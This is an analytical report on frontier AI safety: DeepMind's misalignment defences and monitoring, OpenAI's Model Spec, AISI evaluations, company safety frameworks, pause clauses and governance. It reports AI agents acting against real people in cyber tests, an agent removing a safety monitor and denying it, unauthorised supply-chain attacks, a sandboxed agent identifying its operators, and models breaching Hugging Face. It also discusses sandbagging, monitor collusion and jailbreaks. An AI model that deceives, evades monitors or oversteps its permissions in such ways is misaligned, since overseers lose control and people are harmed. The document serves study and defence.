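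Developers have a commercial reason to grant systems access, since most customers would rather have a system that does the work than one that describes it. Safety testers have a reason too. AISI gave agents internet access in a cyber test to match the tools a real attacker would have, and some of the agents acted against real people, as *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains.

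Armstrong's system would have stayed confined, but OpenAI uses confinement as one stage of development. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes how OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments, during research. When its own staff start using a model, OpenAI uses alignment tests and close monitoring, and it adds protection against misuse when the public gets access.

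Goertzel and Pitt's advice to keep self-improvement slow has had less influence, since people already use AI to speed up AI research. Researchers already disagreed about built-in ethics when these recommendations were made. McLean and colleagues record that Boyles (2018) recommended creating artificial moral agents, while Brundage (2014) saw no hope of building machine ethics on an existing technical core. Some developers now write a description of how they want a model to behave and train it to match. This is closer to Goertzel and Pitt's instruction than to a moral theory written in code.

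### DeepMind's plan

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind intends to build AGI without severe harm, meaning incidents that significantly harm humanity. The AGI it describes would at least match the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, a much higher bar than the well-educated adult in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition.

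For most risks, Shah and colleagues favor releasing a technology in stages, watching for harm and fixing what goes wrong. They reject this approach for severe harm because the first incident could already cause it. Their example is the Manhattan Project, whose scientists had to rule out by calculation the possibility that a nuclear weapon would ignite the atmosphere. They acknowledge that acting early, on little evidence, may lead to measures that turn out to be unnecessary or even counterproductive.

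They divide the risks into four areas:

- **Misuse.** A user deliberately gets the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes, for example by attacking critical infrastructure.
- **Misalignment.** The system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend, for example by giving convincing answers that it knows are wrong.
- **Mistakes.** The system causes harm without realising it, for example by overloading a power line that it did not know needed maintenance.
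- **Structural risks.** Harm comes from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it.

The areas of risk need different remedies. A developer can stop a malicious user by refusing access, but this doesn't work against a misaligned model, which is already inside the developer's systems. Shah and colleagues leave out mistakes because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged release, should make severe accidents very unlikely, and structural risks because these often need new norms or institutions, which a developer cannot easily create. This is a sensible way to limit a technical paper, and they concede that governance is at least as important as the technical work. For example, a company that builds every monitor they describe must still decide who responds to the alerts.

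The plan also depends on four assumptions about how AI will develop.

| Assumption | Consequence for design |
|---|---|
| Nothing in the current way of building AI limits it to human ability | People cannot supervise the strongest systems alone, so AI has to help |
| Powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030 | Developers should favour measures that fit today's training methods and that they can introduce quickly |
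| AI that automates research could speed up its own development | Developers may have little time to react, and AI may have to do more of the safety work |
| General capabilities will not jump far ahead of the computing power and research effort put in | Developers can test their measures as they go and prepare for the next few steps up in scale |

The last assumption matters most. Shah and colleagues say that if AI went in a single step from 2025's chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, they would very likely have missed some major problem. They do not assume that progress will be slow in calendar time, which Goertzel and Pitt wanted. Progress could therefore be smooth relative to computing power and still give a company only weeks to test each step. Shah and colleagues propose handing more of the testing to AI, which helps only if the company can trust that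 AI.

Shah and colleagues set aside the new risks that superintelligence might bring. Bradley's objection that people cannot foresee what a superintelligence would do therefore does not refute their plan, though it remains unanswered. Because they plan for a short timeline, they build their main approach from techniques that developers can apply sooner than formal proof, which Sotala and Yampolskiy thought was the only route to high confidence. They still consider formal methods a worthwhile long-term investment.

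### Measures in the model

Shah and colleagues propose two lines of defence against misalignment. Developers first try to train a model that pursues the intended goals, then surround it with controls that should limit the damage if the training fails. Sotala and Yampolskiy would have called these internal and external constraints.

To train a model towards intended behaviour, developers have a person or another AI system judge its outputs, then adjust the model to make the approved behaviour more likely. A model trained this way can still behave badly in situations that its training did not cover. In "robust training", developers try to find those situations first. They search for inputs that make the model fail, including by automated attack, and add them to the training. They may continue this after release as new failures appear.

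To prevent misuse, developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the refusals. Removing the dangerous knowledge from the model would be better, but Shah and colleagues report that this has proved hard to achieve and may also harm legitimate uses.

Judging outputs gets harder as models improve. Shah and colleagues give the example of a person assessing a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, who may be unable to tell a brilliant move from a blunder. They propose amplified oversight, in which AI helps the person judge. In one version, two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers, and a human judge decides between them. If one copy slips in a subtle error, the other should expose it so that the judge can penalise the first.

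The aim is a judgement as good as the person would reach if they understood all the model's reasons and had unlimited time to reflect. The method breaks a question that is too hard to judge into questions that people can judge, but it is uncertain whether this can achieve the aim. Shah and colleagues only hypothesise that people will judge those questions well, and they note that people may be systematically biased even on fairly simple ones.

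Shah and colleagues also suggest training an agent to tell the user what it is doing, to check before taking an important step that it cannot undo, and to pause if the user reacts unexpectedly badly. An agent that asks permission at every step, however, would be safe but nearly useless. Another suggestion is to limit how freely a model explores during training, which makes it less likely to discover ways of cheating but also less likely to find a good solution that nobody expected. They want researchers to measure these trade-offs.

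Interpretability is the study of the computations inside a model. If it worked well enough, developers could check whether a model's explanation of an answer matched its actual reasoning. They could also catch a model that behaved well only to pass its tests, which Bostrom calls a treacherous turn. Looking inside the model is the most direct way to detect this. In 2025, however, Shah and colleagues called the field "still quite nascent" and wrote that it had not yet made such checks possible.

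### Measures around the model

For the second line of defence, Shah and colleagues borrow from computer security and treat the model as an untrusted insider, like an employee who might be working for someone else. The developer gives it only the permissions its task requires, runs it in a sandbox, records what it does and looks for anomalies. An AI system usually has a narrower job than a human employee, so its permissions can be narrower too.

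A company can also limit people's access to the system. It can offer a dangerous capability only to vetted users, and restrict a user who repeatedly sets off its alarms. It can also limit how many employees have access to the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards.

Monitoring means watching what the system does and stepping in when something looks wrong. Checking everything with the best available monitor would take a lot of compute, so Shah and colleagues recommend a layered approach. A program that needs little compute checks every output and passes the suspicious or unclear ones to a more capable AI system, which can use the methods of amplified oversight. They suggest that developers avoid training the model on the monitor's verdicts, because the model might learn to hide bad behaviour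 rather than stop it.

In December 2026, AISI said that many monitoring techniques were new and that their effectiveness was poorly understood. Models are also becoming harder to oversee by reading the reasoning they write out.

Two lines of defence are better than one only to the extent that they fail independently. As a hypothetical example, suppose that training leaves a model misaligned 10% of the time, that a misaligned model attempts exactly one harmful action, and that the monitor misses 10% of such actions. If the failures are independent, the chance that the model is misaligned and gets a harmful action past the monitor is 1%. But if the monitor is a copy of the same model and shares its bad goals, it might report nothing, and the chance would rise to 10%. Shah and colleagues write that any argument for safety based on supervision must allow for AI monitors that collude with the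 system they watch.

### A written guide to behaviour

To train a model to behave as intended, a developer has to decide what behaviour it wants. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, first released in 2024. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains its structure. Instructions from OpenAI, developers and users have different levels of authority, and the model should follow the higher level when they conflict. No one can override hard rules, such as refusing to help someone make a bomb. Defaults apply unless someone changes them. For example, there is a default against abuse, but the model will generally insult a user who asks it to as a joke.

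OpenAI wants to benefit humanity, but in the same document it rejected building that goal into its models as something to pursue on their own initiative. It argued that if a model chose which instructions to obey based on what was good for society, OpenAI would be in the position of deciding moral questions for everyone.

OpenAI reorganised the Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises:

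- faithfulness to human intent, which means understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it;
- harm minimisation, which means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering foreseeable consequences;
- honesty and transparency about what the model knows, does and is unsure of;
- human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves;
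- care for the circumstances of those affected, for social and professional norms, and for the reliability of the work.

OpenAI treats faithfulness as the foundation. According to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026), most rules are still defaults that users and developers can change, and limits are firm only where people need protection. OpenAI also dropped most of its guidance on style.

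In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it made the change because models now take more consequential actions and will meet situations their instructions do not cover. Models therefore need judgement, and OpenAI tries to say how much. Following instructions only literally will fail in cases nobody anticipated, but a model that decides for itself what someone "really" wants may overrule them. OpenAI gives the example of a user who might later regret sending an angry email. GPT can raise that possibility, but it should not treat its prediction of regret as the user's decision.

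In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version of the spec with the old and found the two similar in philosophy, with the red lines unchanged. Some additions come close to the concerns of AGI risk research. Under these, GPT should support people who try to oversee, correct or shut it down, and should report any evidence that it is misaligned. It should not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden action to another agent. Unless explicitly told otherwise, it should also treat the side effects of its actions as real even when the task looks like a simulation or a test, since an agent that wrongly guesses it is in a simulation could do real damage.

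Mowshowitz objects that the five values often conflict and that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they are little help with hard cases. If that is right, OpenAI has missed the standard it set in March, when it said that its examples are usually near an important decision boundary. Mowshowitz also regrets that OpenAI's list of risks no longer separates misaligned goals from errors in carrying out a task. Shah and colleagues' work supports that complaint. They separate misalignment from mistakes because the two need different remedies, and more testing will help much less against a misaligned system that detects it is being tested than against mistakes.

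Other companies have written comparable documents. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour that the company wants from its model Claude and explains the reasons for them. Anthropic uses it in training. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character with OpenAI's emphasis on rules of action. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, found little independent guidance on writing such documents and listed eight open problems.

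A written guide does not by itself make a model follow it. OpenAI wrote in March that the Spec is mainly for human readers and describes the behaviour it wants, but not every detail of how it produces that behaviour. It said models fall short because training may lag behind the text or accidentally teach something inconsistent with it. It added that training cannot cover every situation, and that a model may learn to give the right answer for the wrong reason and then go wrong in a new situation. Both companies admit that their models do not always follow their documents. Constantin reports that, a week before the October revision, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

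### Controls before release

In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026), AISI called for new technical practices and controls because risks now emerge during development. Much of the advice on misuse assumes that the danger begins later, when outsiders get access to a model. AISI argued that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk and oversee frontier systems.

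AISI wants to work with developers and others on best practice that could later inform formal technical standards, and is not seeking to impose requirements. In September, the British prime minister had committed the government to work towards principles and standards for the secure development of the most capable systems.

By AISI's reasoning, developers need permissions and monitors in place during training and testing as well as after release, because an agent may already have tools, network connections and a difficult goal at those stages. Vetting customers can't control an agent that has no customers yet. AISI applied this reasoning to its own work before asking others to do so. Before resuming its riskiest cyber tests, it tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered the design of the tests and their environments.

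Three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published similar advice the same month. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The agencies call such systems "super intelligence", but the advice is for companies working today. They advise developers to build in technical controls, watch for unexpected activity, and check and secure the monitors. After an incident, developers should verify and strengthen containment before letting the agent run again. The advice to secure the monitors is particularly useful, because an agent could remove much of the second line of defence by switching off its monitor.

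### What tests have found

In October 2026 AISI reported that removing dangerous material from training data was an effective and selective safeguard in open-weight protein models, which anyone can download and modify. It also found that the protection might not survive fine-tuning, meaning further training on new data. That is a serious weakness in models that users can retrain. The results may not apply to general-purpose models.

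The evidence on training towards intended behaviour is mixed. In March 2026 OpenAI released a set of test scenarios covering as much of the Model Spec as it could, and reported that its models' compliance had improved over time. It attributed a small part of the improvement to judging older models by newer rules. But in September AISI found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. These results are compatible, because a model can improve across a broad set of short examples and still get worse at staying within its instructions during a long cyber task, where a failure would do more damage.

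Refusals and other safeguards against misuse are easier to test, because researchers can try to break them. In February 2026 AISI described an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Researchers can use tests like this to measure how much effort it takes to reach a dangerous capability, but Shah and colleagues caution that they do not yet know how to turn that measurement into an estimate of the overall risk.

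Researchers have also tested sandboxes directly. In March 2026, fourteen years after Yampolskiy's paper on confinement, AISI introduced what it called the first benchmark for systematically measuring whether agents can break out of them. A month later it reported an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, inside a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. It learned all this without escaping, and a system would need this kind of knowledge to manipulate its guards.

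Shah and colleagues treat amplified oversight and interpretability as still mainly research directions. The strongest argument for safety they describe is also mainly a research direction. It would require developers to understand a model well enough to certify its outputs without checking every possible input, and Shah and colleagues thought in 2025 that the field was far from this.

For the models of that time, Shah and colleagues relied on the simpler argument that the models could not cause severe harm even if they tried. This argument requires capability tests, but it doesn't depend on alignment, monitoring or confinement working. They warned that the argument might soon stop applying. A developer could then argue that it would notice and stop a harmful action in time, but it would need evidence that its monitors work against a model trying to get past them.

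## Recommendations for testing and release

Once a test shows that a model could cause severe harm if it tried, its developer can no longer argue that it is safe because it lacks the ability. Current guidance tells developers to decide in advance what they will do at that point. They specify dangerous abilities and the safeguards each one requires. If a model shows one of those abilities, the safeguards must be in place before training or release continues. The level of ability that triggers the safeguards is called a capability threshold.

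Anthropic built the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 around what it calls if-then commitments, which require specific safeguards if a model reaches a specific capability (Anthropic, 2026). For example, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would need stricter protection against misuse and theft. Such commitments let a company put off expensive safeguards until a model needs them. They also make the company choose its response before it has a finished product and faces pressure from customers and rivals to release it.

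### From a tolerable risk to a pause

Campos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, start from the amount of risk a company will accept and work towards a threshold. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), their approach combines established practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking with newer practice in AI. The chain runs as follows:

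1. The company sets a risk tolerance, ideally as a probability and a severity.
2. It picks a key risk indicator, which is a measurable proxy for the level of risk, such as a score on a test of hacking ability. It then estimates the score at which a model without extra safeguards would exceed the tolerance.
3. It picks a key control indicator, which is a measurable proxy for how well the safeguards work, and estimates how well they must work to bring the risk back within the tolerance.
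4. It adds a safety margin to both figures, because tests can miss abilities and safeguards can do worse in use than in testing.
5. If a model passes the risk threshold and the safeguards fall short of the control threshold, the company pauses until they are good enough.

The controls come in three kinds. Containment measures limit who can get hold of the model, deployment measures limit what users can do with it, and assurance processes produce evidence that the model will behave safely.

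Here is an example in which every figure is invented. A company will accept at most a 1% chance per year that its model makes possible a cyberattack causing more than $1 billion in damage. It expects 50 criminal groups a year to try. Its key risk indicator is the number of simulated networks, out of 100, that the model can break into. The company estimates that a model scoring 40 would give each group a 0.02% chance of success:

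50 × 0.0002 = 0.01

The expected number of successful attacks is 0.01. When the number is this small, it is close to the probability of a successful attack, so the risk is about 1%, which equals the tolerance. Better software tools might raise a model's score by ten points between tests, so the company requires safeguards for any model that scores 30 or more.

The company's new model scores 60. The company estimates that each group would have a 0.2% chance of success at that level. The key control indicator is the share of misuse attempts that the safeguards stop when hired testers play the criminals.

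| Share of attempts stopped | Calculation | Risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 × 0.002 | 10% |
| 90% | 50 × 0.10 × 0.002 | 1% |
| 92% | 50 × 0.08 × 0.002 | 0.8% |
| 95% | 50 × 0.05 × 0.002 | 0.5% |

Stopping 90% would just meet the tolerance, so the company adds a margin and requires 95%. The testers find that the safeguards stop 92%. Under the rule the company must hold the release, even though its best estimate of the risk, 0.8%, is within the tolerance. A test with a few hundred attempts could easily be off by four percentage points, and if the true figure were 88%, the risk would be 1.2%.

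A real company would struggle to estimate nearly all of these inputs. Nobody knows how many groups would try, and if 500 tried instead of 50, every risk in the table would be ten times higher. The link between a test score and a criminal's chance of success is also mostly guesswork. The groups that get past the safeguards will probably be the most skilled. If the 5% who got through each had a 0.8% chance of success, the risk would be 2%, twice the tolerance, even though the control indicator would still be at the required 95%. The company would also need a separate control indicator for theft of the model's weights.

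Even so, the chain is useful because it shows where people disagree. A critic can dispute the 1%, the 50 groups or the 95%, but has much less to dispute when a company says only that its safeguards are "appropriate".

### What the published frameworks contain

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve that companies had published by December 2025.

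| Element | Number of frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Some form of accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Timing of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests meant to draw out a model's full ability | 7 |

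The conditional rule requires several of these elements together. Only six of the companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42) had all of the following: thresholds, conditions for halting release, and conditions for halting development.

A count like this also includes vague commitments. NVIDIA is counted as setting conditions on development because it mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", a phrase that doesn't specify when a pause would be necessary. The most common thresholds concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research. Most of them depend on adjectives, so someone still has to judge whether a given test result meets them. For example, OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology requires "meaningful" help to novices, and Amazon's requires "material uplift" over existing tools.

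xAI used numbers. Its criterion for release was that a model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. That is a control indicator, since it measures how often the model refuses, and it reveals little about how dangerous the answers would be. xAI also required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on a benchmark that compares what a model states under pressure with what it states when asked neutrally. A model that lied 49% of the time would pass.

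Drawing out a model's full ability was the element that the fewest companies included, but it may matter most to whether a threshold works. A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack will score badly on a hacking test, but anyone who finds a jailbreak can still use its hacking ability. Anthropic's policy at the time therefore called for testing versions without the safety training that could hide such abilities. OpenAI did something similar, and treated any single result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Anthropic also planned to keep a safety margin by checking whether a model needed a full new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, computing power adjusted for better methods) or after six months of other improvements.

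Anthropic has since replaced the document that METR compared. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. The policy opens with recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's own obligations now include a public list of safety goals (the Frontier Safety Roadmap) and regular assessments of the overall danger from its models (Risk Reports).

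Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the list of dangers also changed. The February 2026 version added "high-stakes sabotage", in which a model with wide access to a company's systems manipulates how its successors are trained or used. It dropped nuclear and radiological weapons, as well as cyber operations, which Anthropic had been assessing without a formal threshold. Anthropic did not explain the removals, but Williams and Freund suggest that it may now consider these risks unlikely to end in catastrophe.

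### Safety cases

After testing its model and safeguards, a developer still has to argue in a safety case that the results show the model is safe enough to release. Developers usually rely on one or more of three arguments.

An inability argument is the claim that the model could not cause the harm or help a user cause it. Shah and colleagues relied on this kind of argument in 2025. The argument fails if the tests of dangerous ability were too easy, if the testers did not draw out the model's full ability, or if the model underperformed on purpose (sandbagging). OpenAI listed sandbagging among the abilities it wanted to study because sandbagging would undermine its other tests.

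In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model could cause harm but claims that the measures around it would prevent this. The evidence comes from attacks on those measures, such as red teams trying to get past the filters or researchers telling a model to evade its monitor. The strength of this evidence depends on the attackers' skill, and a human red team may miss tricks that a more capable model would find.

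An alignment argument is the claim that the model would not try to cause harm, although it could. This is the hardest kind of argument to support, because a model that was hiding harmful aims until it could act on them (a "treacherous turn") could pass the same tests as a safe one.

Google DeepMind's framework, as METR quotes it, has two illustrative levels that mark roughly where the first two arguments stop working. At the first level, a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without added safeguards, DeepMind could not rule out the model seriously undermining human control, so an inability argument no longer works. At the second, DeepMind could not rule this out even while monitoring the model's outputs, including its written reasoning. A control argument based on such monitoring then fails too, and DeepMind would need either a stronger form of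 control or an alignment argument.

Safety cases put judgement calls in writing but do not remove the need for them. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that disputed judgement calls over whether to block a model seem impossible to avoid given the current state of risk assessment.

### How the rule worked at Anthropic

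Anthropic published the first of these frameworks and has described how the rule worked in practice. In May 2025 it activated its "ASL-3" safeguards, a stricter set meant mainly to keep people with modest resources from getting chemical or biological weapons. To meet its own standard, it had to build better classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic says the rule prompted this work and that the burden was reasonable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first version.

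The thresholds worked less well. Anthropic had expected to know when a model crossed one, but found that when a model was close, tests could leave it unclear whether it had. In biology, its models now pass most of the quick tests, so Anthropic can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low. But passing these tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

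When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the safeguards anyway. That is a sensible precaution for one company, but it weakened another of the policy's aims. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would be a clear public signal that would persuade other companies and governments to act, and an announcement that it is unsure is a poor signal.

Williams and Freund also note that under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. Any rule has this flaw if the company that would have to pause also decides whether the condition for pausing has been met, and an ambiguous threshold makes it worse.

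### How the pause clauses changed

Anthropic once promised publicly that it would not "train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. In the version of its policy that METR compared, it said it would "pause training" if a model in training became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, and would not resume until that security was in place and sufficient.

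Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released on 24 February 2026, removed the general commitment. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections, from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises only to "strive to advance these recommendations" for the industry, which include security strong enough to stop governments from stealing model weights. Anthropic had previously committed to that level of security itself.

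Anthropic's main reason is that one company cannot make the industry safe by stopping. It argues that if it paused while others continued, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that governments have acted slowly and that one company may be unable to implement some of the safeguards alone, citing a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged its own highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

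Anthropic's old commitment to pause was weaker than it sounded. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second extended this exception to any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many people still understood the pause as binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

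Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept it. They thought it better to drop the promise openly than to keep one that Anthropic would not follow, and they valued the new Risk Reports, particularly because these also cover some models that only Anthropic's staff can use. They still saw a loss, because a company that breaks a promise to pause attracts scrutiny and perhaps regulators, whereas one that reports unacceptable risk and then justifies going ahead will not. Anthropic also sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact, with outside review required only in narrow circumstances. Their conclusion seems right about honesty, but the new policy constrains Anthropic less than the old one appeared to.

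OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, allowed further development of a model only if its risk after safeguards was "high" or lower, not "critical". The 2025 version in METR's comparison similarly requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards for a model at the "Critical" level. But it also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's reason is close to Anthropic's, though OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would acknowledge the adjustment publicly. Its leadership can also accept whatever risk remains after safeguards.

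Google DeepMind made its clause more flexible. In 2024 it wrote that if a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready, it would put deployment or development on hold or take additional precautions. The later version in METR's comparison instead describes when DeepMind will consider a model's risk acceptable "for further development or deployment", for example when it has applied the recommended level of security, or when it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly "outweigh the risks". METR counts the clause as a condition for halting, but the clause only implies that DeepMind would halt if the risk were not acceptable. DeepMind has argued that its safeguards will protect society only if other developers adopt similar ones.

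Meta's clause has the bluntest wording in the same comparison. If a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot reduce the risk, "we will stop development". The procedure is less strict, because Meta pauses while it investigates whether anything else would prevent the catastrophe. If it finds such a barrier, it updates the framework with new scenarios and assesses the model again. Meta's reason is that a model may be able to carry out a dangerous scenario without making the catastrophe achievable. That is reasonable as risk analysis, but it means the company can end a pause by revising the test that caused it.

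### A threshold Anthropic says it has met

The February revision also changed Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Under the old policy, a model reached the next level if it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. The new threshold was AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic acknowledged that readers had noticed two possible meanings. AI might double the rate at which AI capabilities improve, or only double the productivity of researchers. These could differ a great deal, because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for computing power. Version 3.1 clarified the definition, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the threshold as a doubling in the pace at which capabilities improve.

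In an amended prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. On 10 November 2026 it filed another amendment saying that it had met it, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It did not base the decision on effects observed from current models. A day earlier, in the system card (the published safety assessment) for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the system card concerns one model and the filing concerns where the company's research is heading.

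Outside evidence suggested that Anthropic was at least close to the threshold. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that METR's researchers believed AI was responsible for much of the increase. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Outsiders can check only part of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help other developers move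 faster.

Acting on a forecast makes sense for this kind of risk. If AI is speeding up its own development, a company that waits for proof may find that the next model is already finished. But the decision had limited consequences. According to Williams and Freund, reaching the threshold under version 3.0 commits Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals in its Roadmap, which Anthropic calls public goals and not hard commitments. Under the old policy, reaching the researcher threshold would have required an "affirmative case" explaining how Anthropic had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. The industry is now being advised to make a similar case.

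### The training delay

On 30 November, twenty days after the filing, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if not satisfied with its progress by January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects stopping AI development altogether but argues for slowing it enough to manage the danger.

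Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland's estimate, based on the AI Futures Project's model, is that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The main reason is that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, so the large training run can use whatever the researchers learn in the meantime. Amodei acknowledges that this will recover some of the lost time, but "far from all" of it, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

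Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Lifland expects this to have a larger effect. According to the forecasting model, if Anthropic kept this up throughout a period of rapid AI progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that the delay is limited because research would continue with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly worse. Because both estimates come from the same model, their rough agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

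Anthropic might also gain more than a delay of two or three days. Rojas reports that it moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens in earlier months. If they make the weights much harder to steal before the next model exists, that could matter more than when the model arrives. But the estimated delay gives people outside Anthropic very little extra time to prepare.

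The delay resembles the conditional rule, since training waits for better safeguards, but no published threshold triggered it. It ends when Anthropic is satisfied, which outsiders cannot check as they could a stated control indicator. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might simply have reached a natural gap between training runs. Another replied that a false claim this public would probably bring out a whistleblower. Anthropic's separate pause on the general release of new frontier models is closer to the rule, because it lasts until a particular safeguard, the classifiers that detect misuse, improves.

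OpenAI has paused training too, after its models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Its chief executive Sam Altman said the breach had forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A capability threshold should trigger a pause before such an incident happens. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

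## Recommendations for running the organisation

A commitment to pause works only if someone at the company can enforce it against colleagues who want to release the product. Recommendations on running the organisation therefore cover who makes a decision, who checks it and who can object. Most of them come from banking, aviation and other industries with a longer history of serious mistakes.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI developers need something similar because they pursue capability, speed and market position while also judging whether their own systems are too risky to release. Safety staff can come under pressure to check less or sign off early.

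### One release, three lines of defence

Banks commonly split risk management among "three lines of defence": the people who take the risk, the people who oversee them, and internal auditors who check that both groups do their jobs. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that a company's safeguards stop 92% of misuse attempts but its own rule requires 95%. The product team wants to release the model anyway because its best estimate of the risk is still within the company's tolerance.

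The product team and the model's engineers are the first line of defence. They run the tests, build the safeguards and write the safety case. They know the model best, but they are also under pressure to meet a launch date.

The second line of defence is a risk team. It answers to an executive risk officer, a senior manager responsible for managing risk and not for launching products. The team objects that the rule includes a margin for error, and the officer refuses to approve the release. Without such an officer, an engineer with the same objection would have to persuade their own manager. Mylius's hazard analysis included a failure of this kind, in which security staff lacked the authority to insist on a shutdown.

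The risk officer may still work for the chief executive, who may side with the product team. If so, the dispute should go to a board risk committee, a group of directors who oversee how the company handles risk. This keeps executives from accepting a serious danger to the public without the board's knowledge. The committee can hold the release until the safeguards reach 95%, or accept 92% and record its reasons. Its decision needs to be binding, because if it can only advise, the chief executive still decides. In September 2024 OpenAI gave a board committee the authority to delay launches over safety concerns, Peters reports in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*.

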